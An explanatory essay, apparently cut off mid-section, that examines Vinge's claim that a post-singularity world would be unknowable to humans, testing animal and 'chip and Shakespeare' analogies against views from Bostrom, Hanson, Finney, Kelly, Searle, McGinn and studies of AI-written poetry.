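# Can humans understand a world after the singularity? The argument from "explaining Shakespeare to a chip"

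## The claim that the future becomes unknowable

The technological singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans begin to drive events. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word this sense in the early 1980s. He also claimed that people today cannot know what the world beyond that point will be like. This claim is stronger than saying that the future is uncertain. Nobody knows who will win an election twenty years from now, but a voter today would understand the result on hearing it. If Vinge was right, waiting and studying would not help in the same way, because the obstacle lies in the human mind.

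A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. A posthuman is a being, artificial or descended from humans, whose mental abilities lie far outside the present human range. People who defend the unknowability claim usually argue by analogy with animals, saying that the posthuman world would be as far beyond people as human life is beyond a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Vinge built on two earlier ideas, neither of which contained the unknowability claim.

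### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The first came from John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, who died in February 1957. Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years, recalled in his memoir *John von Neumann* (1958) a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is about how people live, with no mention of smarter minds or of any limit on what people can understand. Vinge later read such a limit into it. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he took von Neumann to mean that progress would make the situation unknowable. He said his own notion had a different cause, which was technology creating something smarter than a human.

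In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

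Machines could leave people far behind and people might still understand what is happening. Good's proviso even assumes that people could follow the machine's advice on a subject as hard as how to control it.

Vinge traced his claim to a 1982 scientific panel, where it occurred to him that once machines reached human-level intelligence, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. The essay lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005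 or after 2030.

The essay's main argument is about speed. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that people would then have to discard their models of how the world works.

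Vinge's phrase "opaque wall across the future" describes the experience of science-fiction writers. Those who extrapolated carefully from known technology had once been able to set their boldest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they found that they soon reached the unknowable. Their experience is good evidence that plausible stories about superhuman minds are hard to write, but much weaker evidence that nothing about such minds can be known. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies, above all the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or a day after the singularity.

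He nevertheless made some specific guesses about what would follow the singularity. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. A dog's mind run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, he suggested, would never produce a human insight. He thought strongly superhuman beings would probably exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves.

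### An undefined point and a horizon

In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point where an equation breaks down. The simplest example is 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero from above and has no value at zero, because division by zero is undefined. When a physical theory produces such a point, physicists doubt the theory. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton treats division by zero in a prediction as a sure sign that new laws or regularities will set in. The breakdown can also be local, since 1/*x* has ordinary values on both sides of zero.

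The other image is the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light escapes. The Long Now Foundation, in an account of Vinge's metaphor, distinguishes this horizon from the singularity itself, the extremely dense centre where, according to Stephen Hawking, the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down. An undefined point is a fault in the theory, which a better theory might repair. An event horizon hides things because of where the observer is, even if the theory is sound.

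Vinge's first published version, in *Omni* magazine in 1983, combined the two. He described a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Later he was more careful. In a *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), the editor Kevin Kelly described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite. Vinge did not take up the infinity, but said the name fitted because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Ten years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he said he had taken from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there need become infinite, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable than what came before.

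So Vinge mainly meant the first image, a model that fails, but without the infinity. He also wanted to convey the idea of a horizon, but he resisted using that word as the name. In *Singularity* (1998), an email from September of that year, he conceded that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon, the everyday kind that recedes as one walks towards it. He thought the word was too mild for everyone else because it recalled earlier technological horizons, which human minds had been flexible enough to take in.

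### Three claims under one name

That email was part of the most thorough early examination of the idea. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explained that he organized the exchange because thousands of conversations about the singularity had ranged so widely that few had stayed on one topic long enough to test it.

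The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different days, meant different things by the word. He separated three:

- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates minds greater than human ones.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond a certain point, people can predict next to nothing. Bostrom stressed how strong this is. It means that knowledge of the later world cannot be had at all, which goes well past saying that people have little of it now.

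Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but that it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true and the third failed, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom called this question purely verbal but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. With the singularity defined as the point at which smarter minds begin to drive events, it would have happened, and Vinge would have been wrong about what people could know of it.

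Someone can accept one of the three claims and reject another. Max More, another contributor, accepted Superintelligence but not Verticality. He agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence and eventually surpass it, but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and More thought these needs would spread its effects over years. Alexander Chislenko wrote that for most people the point of unpredictability had already arrived, since nobody had a relevant model of how technology and society were developing together. His view is close to the reverse of Vinge's, because it has unpredictability arriving without a superhuman mind.

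Bostrom thought that even if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, it would be reasonable to predict that the new minds would spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if their makers chose their values, anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about what the minds would do with the matter they reached. Either prediction may be wrong, but a person can accept a singularity and make both without contradiction. Unknowability is therefore not part of the definition of a singularity, and anyone who claims that the future becomes unknowable needs a separate argument for it.

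Bostrom also objected on practical grounds that people who truly accepted Unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. This consequence is unwelcome, but it does not disprove the claim. Vinge's own summary during the discussion (Vinge 1998, in *Singularity*) was milder than the slogan. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which leaves room for some understanding.

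Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology who also took part in Hanson's exchange, had sorted the singularity differently. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick relayed Sandberg's three versions there. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is when a long S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens, because it is too weird.

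Only two of these versions involve a failure of knowledge, and the failure differs between them. At the Inflexion Point, the future if anything gets easier to forecast, since change slows down. Broderick called the Wall's resemblance to the Transcension a side-effect of ignorance, since a world can baffle its observers even if the laws of physics and the basic nature of things haven't changed. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because people would say that nothing could be predicted about the world after the singularity and end the discussion there, much as a believer might by appealing to the will of God.

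Later surveys treat the prediction horizon as one of several meanings of "singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and attributed the prediction horizon to Vinge. He credited Bostrom with first noticing the three main groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. An essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) likewise lists the "Event Horizon" as one of three schools of thought, alongside Accelerating Change and the Intelligence Explosion.

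### What there is to know, and who is to know it

"Unknowable" still covers too much, because a person can know about a future world in several ways and have one without the others.

Prediction does not require certainty. The physicist Michael Nielsen, writing in Hanson's exchange, gave the example of the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability of winning. By this standard, a future is wholly unpredictable only if people have no grounds to think any outcome more likely than another. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess. For rain on a particular street, it is a couple of weeks away at most.

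Explaining something means saying why it happens. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer without being able to explain why the two are connected. Other events can be explained but not predicted. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recalls that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock loosened by frost and balanced on a mountainside. An imperceptible nudge decides which valley the rock falls into, so prediction becomes impossible. But the rock, the slope and both valleys are easy to understand, and anyone can explain the fall afterwards.

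Imagining something, in the sense needed here, means grasping what it would be like to live through it. A couple expecting their first child may know the due date and all the relevant biology and still have little idea what the following year will feel like. Bostrom similarly argued that people might correctly predict that superintelligent minds would arrange a universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, yet have no idea how its pleasures would feel. He accepted that posthumans could in that respect be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop anyone from predicting much of what posthumans did.

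Vinge's wording moved among the three. "Completely unknowable", in 1995, rules out all of them. "Less understandable", in 1998, is mainly about explanation and is a matter of degree. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. Taken literally, that is a claim about imagination, but he concluded from it that long-term planning becomes impractical if a singularity is coming, which is a claim about prediction. The couple with the due date can still plan, so his conclusion needs more support than the comparison gives it.

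The word "humans" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to people whose understanding is unaided, aided or enhanced. Unaided understanding is what a present-day brain can grasp without enhancement and without machines that do part of the thinking. Few people, for example, can multiply 4,738 by 6,291 in their heads. Aided understanding uses the same brain with help from writing, computers, colleagues or an AI that explains. With a pencil, most adults can find the answer and check each step. Enhancement changes the brain or mind itself. Coffee does this slightly for an hour or two, while an implant that made the answer as obvious as two plus two would do it drastically.

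Vinge tended to group aid and enhancement together. His 1993 essay uses "Intelligence Amplification" for both direct links between brain and computer and the team of a PhD and a good workstation, which he thought could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Assessing the unknowability claim requires separating the two. The claim would be false if an ordinary person could understand the later world with a patient explainer and good tools. It would hold if understanding required a rebuilt brain, because whoever understood that world would no longer be a human of the present kind. Vinge's remark about the horizon fits this second case, as do the notes for a talk by Vinge (2010), in which he reported the hope that the singularity might be as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions for people who were themselves growing smarter.

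### The argument in steps

Vinge never set his reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Some minds cannot grasp what other minds do.** A goldfish may spend years in a lawyer's office and learn nothing about law. Taken as a statement about goldfish, this is hard to dispute.

2. **Humans will stand in that relation to posthumans.** Here the argument passes from observed animals to beings that nobody has met, and the comparison with lesser minds has to carry the whole weight. Hanson rejected the premise. In his view the important divide runs between minds that can think abstractly and minds that cannot, and humans are already on the right side of it.

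3. **Posthumans will shape the world.** Nielsen thought this highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to run everything (the physicist Richard Feynman, he noted, never ran for president), and they may want things for which humans do not compete, much as people and bacteria each dominate the Earth in their own way. Vinge replied that humans and superhumans might plausibly share the same territory. If they did, parts of human life could stay as familiar as they are now.

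4. **So humans cannot model the world after the singularity.** This follows only with a further assumption that usually goes unstated: to model a world, one must grasp the minds that shape it. Finney (1998), in the discussion on the email list, offered a reason to doubt that. People may be as ants to the intelligences that come after the singularity, but ants, he pointed out, successfully predict some of what humans do.

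## Explaining Shakespeare to a chip, and people to a goldfish

The second premise of Vinge's argument, that humans will stand to posthumans as animals stand to humans, rests on comparisons. One of them puts a computer chip in the animal's place. Nobody could explain *Hamlet* to a piece of silicon, and the world after the singularity would be as far beyond people as *Hamlet* is beyond the chip. This thought experiment has no known author. As an argument it has three lines:

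1. A chip cannot understand Shakespeare, and no explanation would change that.
2. Humans stand to the posthuman world as the chip stands to Shakespeare.
3. So humans cannot understand the posthuman world, and no explanation would change that.

The first line is true, at least of a bare chip, and the third follows from the other two. Nobody can check the second directly, because no posthuman world exists, so its support has to come from analogies that people can examine now.

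### Hesse's test of an analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out a way to judge such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). One of her examples was the old picture of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and gas molecules both move and collide, and Hesse called these known similarities the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the balls' color and shine, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers the features of billiard balls that physicists have neither found in molecules nor ruled out. This is the useful part, because it can suggest something new about molecules.

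Hesse also required a causal link between the shared trait and the predicted one. Chocolate poisons dogs because they break down one of its ingredients, theobromine, very slowly. A vet therefore has some reason to keep chocolate away from another animal with the same slow metabolism, but not from one that merely has the same coat. To apply her condition to minds, we would ask why the chip or the animal fails to understand, and whether the same cause is present in humans.

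The table applies the test to the chip and to three animals. Vinge used the goldfish, Tim Urban of the blog Wait But Why used a chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper, and Hal Finney discussed insects.

| Comparison | Known to be shared with humans | Known to differ | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and Shakespeare | Finite memory and speed | A bare chip has no concepts and no curiosity | Nothing relevant, until a program runs on the chip |
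| Goldfish and people | A brain that evolved for other tasks | A goldfish has no language and cannot ask what people are doing | Whether human thought has a ceiling that no explanation can lift |
| Chimpanzee and skyscraper | A primate brain, social life, some use of tools | Chimpanzees have no symbolic language of their own | Whether there is another step as large as language above the human level |
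| Insects and people | A need to act around beings they cannot fully model | Insects rely mostly on instinct, while humans can revise a model in an afternoon | Whether posthuman behaviour has patterns simple enough for people to track |

### The chip and the program that runs on it

The chip analogy does worst on this test. A chip fails to understand Shakespeare because it has no mind, and humans have minds, so the cause of its failure doesn't apply to them. Saying that a chip falls short of Shakespeare may even be a category mistake, which means applying a description to the wrong kind of thing. A bookshelf doesn't understand Shakespeare either, but that isn't evidence that the plays are deep.

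The chip also cannot understand a nursery rhyme or a shopping list, so its failure to understand *Hamlet* has nothing to do with the play's difficulty. If the comparison worked, it would prove that people could not understand even a posthuman shopping list, which is more than most defenders of the unknowability claim want to prove.

A defender can reply that the chip stands for an extreme case. Humans might lack some faculty as completely as the chip lacks a mind, and be just as unaware of the lack. This is coherent, and hard for humans to rule out. But on this reading the chip only illustrates such a lack, and gives no reason to think that humans have one.

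The example is also out of date. Programs running on chips now discuss *Hamlet*, compare readings of it and write sonnets on request. The chip itself still has nothing particular to do with the play, since the same hardware could run payroll software. Similarly, no single neuron understands Shakespeare, but that doesn't show that people can't. If anything on the machine understands the play, it is the whole running system.

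People have long disputed whether such a system understands anything. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that it doesn't in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers that a native speaker might have written, yet Searle knows no Chinese. He argued that a program does no more than he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a language model trained only on text has no way to learn what the text is about.

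Those who answer yes usually say that the man in Searle's room is one component, like the chip, and that the understanding belongs to the room as a whole. Searle replied that he could memorize the rulebook, work outdoors and still know no Chinese. His critics answered that his head would then contain a second system that did know Chinese. This dispute reflects a disagreement about what "understand" means. If understanding *Hamlet* means being able to paraphrase a speech, answer a new question about it and catch a bad reading, current systems understand a good deal of it. If it also requires experience of grief or of having a father, they probably do not, though nobody has a test that would settle the matter.

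The chip argument gets little support whether or not the systems understand Shakespeare. If they do, silicon was never the obstacle, and understanding that looked permanently out of reach became possible with the right program. If they don't, then a system can answer questions about Shakespeare and continue a speech in a convincing style without understanding any of it. Humans might likewise get a long way in predicting and dealing with a posthuman world without understanding it.

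The first answer still gives Vinge's side some support. Engineers trained these programs on enormous amounts of text rather than explaining Shakespeare to them as a teacher explains a play to a class. The training changed the programs themselves, so it was closer to enhancement than to aid.

### What readers make of machine poems

Several experiments have measured how well programs imitate poets. In *Artificial intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink (2021) tested poems by GPT-2, an early language model. Readers could tell these from human poems when the researchers chose the GPT-2 poems at random, but not reliably when people had first picked the best ones.

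In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, including Shakespeare. They used the first poems it produced rather than having people select from its output. Then 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one of the poets and five imitating that poet, and guessed whether a human or a machine had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time.

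The readers did worse than if they had tossed a coin. Over more than 16,000 guesses, so large a shortfall is not due to chance, which means that the readers noticed a difference between the two kinds of poem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery suggested that the machine's poems were simpler, and that readers with little experience of poetry mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a computer's incoherence. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm, and generally rated the machine's poems higher. People who had been led to expect a machine's work gave lower ratings, whether a human or a machine had written the poem.

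The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest. Its readers were also not experts. Shakespeare is often difficult, so if readers like a poem because it is easy, that is weak evidence that the model understands him.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon set a harder test, though with prose, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with graduate training in creative writing competed against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, 28 of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which.

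When the models were given a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts clearly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and anything lower favours the human writing. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, continuing its training on one author's complete works, and the experts now preferred the model's writing. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

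A prompt resembles an explanation because it describes what is wanted without changing the model, whereas fine-tuning changes it. For these experts, describing a style to the model was not enough, but altering the model was. Vinge's side would expect the same pattern between humans and posthumans. However, this is one experiment on the models of 2025, and lay readers had mixed views even of the prompted passages. It also measured how good an imitation looks to a reader, not what the imitator understands.

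### Goldfish and chimpanzees

A goldfish at least has some kind of mind, and its owner can teach it where food appears. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand the conversation he and his interviewer were having. He added that he believed more strongly than most people in an event horizon that nobody can see beyond.

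Vinge was less definite about which animal to use. On the email list where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his idea, he put the coming change at about the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, then added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. Humans last shared an ancestor with chimpanzees roughly six or seven million years ago, and with goldfish more than 400 million years ago. If either animal will do, the comparison suggests that the gap would be large but doesn't measure it. In his 2005 talk, Vinge considered the printing press, fire, the beginning of life and the rise of humankind as analogies, and said the last was "perhaps" the closest.

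Some of his animal comparisons are about power. In *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, a version of the 1993 essay, he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. That may well be right, but people can understand things they can't control, as volcanologists understand a good deal about volcanoes.

Hanson, whose argument rests on the human capacity for general language, held that goldfish cannot understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. If so, the goldfish is more like the chip than it seems, since its trouble is not with human affairs in particular. People will also have built the first posthumans or turned into them, whereas goldfish had no part in making people. A defender of the analogy can fairly say that this difference matters less than it used to. Engineers train modern AI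 systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so a builder may know how a system came about and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Even so, the builders choose the training material and can run the system as often as they like under conditions they control, which gives them a much better chance to study it than goldfish have had to study people.

The chimpanzee is a better example for Vinge's argument because it is so close to us. Urban's version on Wait But Why first separates speed from quality, much as Vinge had done with the dog. Even with its brain running thousands of times faster, a chimpanzee could not work out in a decade how to use special tools to assemble an intricate model, which takes a person a few hours. The chimpanzee also fails to see that there is anything to work out. Urban wrote that it can get to know humans and skyscrapers but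 will never realize that humans built the skyscrapers, because in its world anything that large is part of nature.

Urban then drew biological intelligence as a staircase, with the chimpanzee a little below the human. He argued that a machine two steps above the human would be as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, and that people could not understand its abilities even if it tried to explain them. A machine near the top would be as far above people as people are above ants. He concluded that there is "no way to know what ASI [artificial superintelligence] will do".

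Urban had no scale on which to measure the distance from chimpanzee to human as two steps, so the claim that a machine two steps above people would baffle them is an assumption built into his drawing. The conclusion also moves from explanation to prediction. Someone who could not follow a machine's reasoning might still know a fair amount about what it would do, and Urban soon reported Bostrom's view that the possible outcomes fall into two broad categories, extinction or a kind of immortality for the human species.

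The skyscraper is the strongest part of the case, because the chimpanzee is unaware of its own ignorance. On Urban's account, it has no idea that anyone could build a skyscraper. But his readers differ from the chimpanzee here too, because they can suppose that a superintelligence would do things they could not follow. They can also look at a strange object and ask who made it and why, even if they might get no answer or sometimes mistake a machine's work for a natural event.

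Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, rejected the chimpanzee comparison altogether. Humans differ from chimpanzees partly because they are strongly inclined to learn from one another and cooperate more within their groups, and symbolic language arose from such differences. Any educated person can learn about the deep history of life or the physical limits on space travel and computation, which no chimpanzee can do. Vinding called this a step from zero to one. If that step is what separates the two species, a machine that is much better at what humans already do is not separated from humans in the same way.

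The best reply to the claim that humans can understand anything is to ask how intelligent a person must be for it to hold. In *why do people think humans are stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant claimed that an intelligent, motivated person with pen, paper and a laptop could grasp anything given enough time. Another asked whether this was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and finally at what IQ it suddenly became true. If a person with an IQ ten points lower can't understand everything, it would be odd if gaining ten points brought only speed.

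The question is a good one, but a threshold can be real even if it is blurred. Children don't learn to read at an exact moment, but reading is still different in kind from not reading. The question does undermine any confidence that today's cleverest people happen to be past the last threshold. Vinding's argument has the same weakness. Language is the only step of its size that anyone has been able to study, and we can't infer from a single case whether there are others.

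In the debate by Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey wrote that the internet civilization of 1998 was already "superhumanly incomprehensible" to some people then alive. He meant this to support the idea that the horizon moves with the observer. But a person who has never seen a computer can learn to use one, and that person's children can learn to program it. Lorrey described a gap in experience that teaching can close, unlike the gap between a goldfish and people.

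For Vinge, the way to cross the larger gap was always to change the learner. The hero of his early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised to a human level. In the interview that Orban published, Vinge recalled the roboticist Hans Moravec telling him in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said he intended to ride the curve himself, so he would see quite clearly what was going on.

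Vinge raised a doubt about becoming posthuman on the email list in 1998. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, and one could call the child an improved embryo, but the change is so large that it seems strange to say that one individual has moved on to better things. If becoming posthuman is like that, somebody will understand the new world, but it isn't obvious that it will be the same person who began the change.

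### Insects that know enough

Finney accepted, for the sake of argument, that posthumans might be to people as people are to insects, and then asked what insects can do. He wrote that they probably have no "understanding" in the human sense and may be little more than nature's robots. Saying that they fail to understand people is therefore as empty as saying that a chip does. The comparison works only if "understanding" is translated into something that insects have.

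Finney's translation was a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it is tired, so its instincts must contain a rough but true picture of its surroundings. He proposed judging that picture by whether it predicts humans in as much detail as it predicts everything else.

By this standard insects do reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is a successful prediction because some of the people who approach them want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people, often to people's detriment. None of these insects understands human concepts such as mortgages. Finney concluded that humans could expect to draw some simple conclusions about posthuman behaviour without approaching the full power of posthuman thought. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might be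 an example.

The best reply is that insects succeed because natural selection had millions of years to fit instincts like the butterfly's to large animals in general. Those instincts happened to work with people too, but they can fail badly when people do something new. Samuel Fabian and colleagues filmed insects around lamps with high-speed cameras for *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (2024) and found that the insects tilt their backs towards the light. For most of evolutionary history the brightest direction was up, so this kept insects level, but near a lamp it makes them fly in circles. Vinge made a similar point in the 2008 interview when he said that even Stone Age humans must have looked "preternaturally fast" to the animals around them, which could adapt only at the pace of evolution. Human intuitions about other minds come from living among humans, so they could fail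 with a posthuman as insects' instincts fail near a lamp.

Unlike a moth, people can notice that their rule has stopped working and try another, if events leave them time. But people also want to know more than a flea, which needs warm blood and somewhere to hide. They want to know whether there will be work, whether the children will be safe and who will make the decisions. This makes Finney's standard, success at one's own purposes, much harder for people to meet. His argument refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but it leaves open whether people could predict the things they care about most.

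Hanson (1998) objected to the ant image itself. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message sent the day after Finney first posted his argument, he wrote that it "suggests a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". He meant artificial intelligence, cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy, which have produced many useful concepts for sorting and understanding minds, whereas ants have no science. Damien Sullivan, whom Hanson was answering, could believe in minds that moved too fast to follow, or in one that combined Einstein, Bach and Darwin, but had trouble with a superintelligence that people could not understand at all. A defender would say that both men were relying on concepts drawn from the minds known so far. The dispute is about how well those concepts would apply to other kinds of minds.

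### Whether there is a ladder

All these comparisons rank minds, with the insect or the goldfish at the bottom, then the chimpanzee, the human and the posthuman. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a well-known argument based on this ranking, which the author once found really convincing. The argument is that, on a single scale, the distance from an average person to Einstein is trivial compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee, so an AI that took ten years to climb from mouse to chimpanzee might pass from average person to Einstein overnight.

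Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, denied that any such scale exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he compared the usual graph of intelligence to a measure of loudness, on which a small animal is quiet, a genius is loud and a superintelligence is louder still. Zoologists have no measure that would rank any mixed group of animals, such as a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, from dullest to brightest, as they should if intelligence were like loudness.

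Kelly argued that evolution has no ladder either, because every living species, including bacteria and cockroaches, has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. Species have different mixtures of abilities. A squirrel, by his account, can remember where several thousand acorns are for years, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly expected AI to bring many new mixtures, "extra-human" minds that would be outside human experience but not above it.

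Animal research offers some support for doubting that intelligence is a simple ladder. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, 2007) showed that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat university students at recalling where numerals had flashed up on a screen. People who later practised the task reached similar scores, but if intelligence were a simple ladder, we would not expect a chimpanzee to compete with them at all.

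Defenders of the ladder do not need a single scale. If one mind is better than another at memory, reasoning, planning and everything else on the list, it ranks higher however anyone weighs the items. A superintelligence, by definition, ranks above humans in almost this way. The parrot and the octopus may both rank below it even if neither ranks above the other.

Kelly doubted that such a mind could exist. He wrote that engineers cannot make one device best at everything, and that an all-purpose mind would lose to specialists. That is true when resources are fixed, but a machine can be larger than a brain, use more power and call on specialist programs when it needs them. Progress since Kelly wrote has also gone against him, as a single language model now writes verse, software and mathematical proofs. He may still be right that there are limits. He asked what evidence there is that the limit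 of intelligence is not at the human level or slightly above it, and the staircase analogy does not provide any.

Kelly's objection weakens the unknowability claim less than it might appear to. His own list of possible future minds includes one that uses quantum computing and whose logic people could not understand. A mind that is merely better at human kinds of thinking might even be easier to follow than one that thinks in an unfamiliar way, much as a club player can understand a chess master's plan once the master explains it. If intelligence isn't a single ladder, a mind's rank doesn't show whether people could understand it, so that has to be settled ability by ability. For example, a pocket calculator is better than people at multiplication, but many people understand how multiplication works.

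## Ideas and experiences that may lie beyond human minds

It may help to ask what there is to understand, because ranking minds does not settle what people could understand. In the email debate about Vinge's idea, Bailey (1998) argued in *Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue* that the question is more about the nature of knowledge than about how capable a superintelligence (SI) is. If some knowledge will always be beyond human intelligence, a superintelligence that had it could build a world that people cannot understand. If no knowledge is beyond human intelligence, the superintelligence would only be quicker and better informed.

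People usually share ideas in words, and a teacher can explain a theorem to a student who has never seen it. But nobody has managed to explain the taste of pineapple to someone who has never eaten it, so ideas and experiences need to be considered separately.

### Concepts that a mind cannot form

Rats can learn fairly complicated mazes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky has often pointed out that no rat could learn one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). More training would not help, because a rat cannot form the concept of a prime number. A person who has never heard of primes lacks only the knowledge, which a teacher could supply in ten minutes.

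The rat's condition is called cognitive closure, a term the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to an idea if its way of forming concepts can never produce that idea. McGinn stressed that a mind's inability to grasp something is no evidence that it isn't real, since prime numbers exist whether or not rats can understand them.

McGinn's own candidate for human closure was the link between the brain and consciousness. People can detect their pains only by introspection and their neurons only by observing the brain. McGinn argued that theories built on observing the brain would only introduce more physical concepts of the same sort. He concluded that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans cannot form a concept of it. Many philosophers reject this. Physicists have arrived at concepts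 such as the quantum state, which resembles nothing anyone had observed, and McGinn gave no decisive reason why brain scientists could not do the same.

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if a mind has any built-in structure, that structure restricts the concepts it can form, so there will be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He thought a mind that could form every possible concept would be much harder to explain than one with limits.

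Nobody can give an example of an idea that is closed to all humans, because giving it would mean having it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel avoided this problem by imagining people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They have a language and know a good deal about the world, but can never understand general relativity. If they were the only people who existed, relativity would still hold, although nobody could conceive of it. Nagel then imagined beings as far beyond ordinary adults in understanding as adults are beyond these people. Such beings could truthfully say that adults cannot conceive of certain things, and this might be true even if no such beings exist.

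In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey understands neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so it is not puzzled. Humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and Dennett doubted that a creature could understand a question so well and yet be unable in principle to understand the answer.

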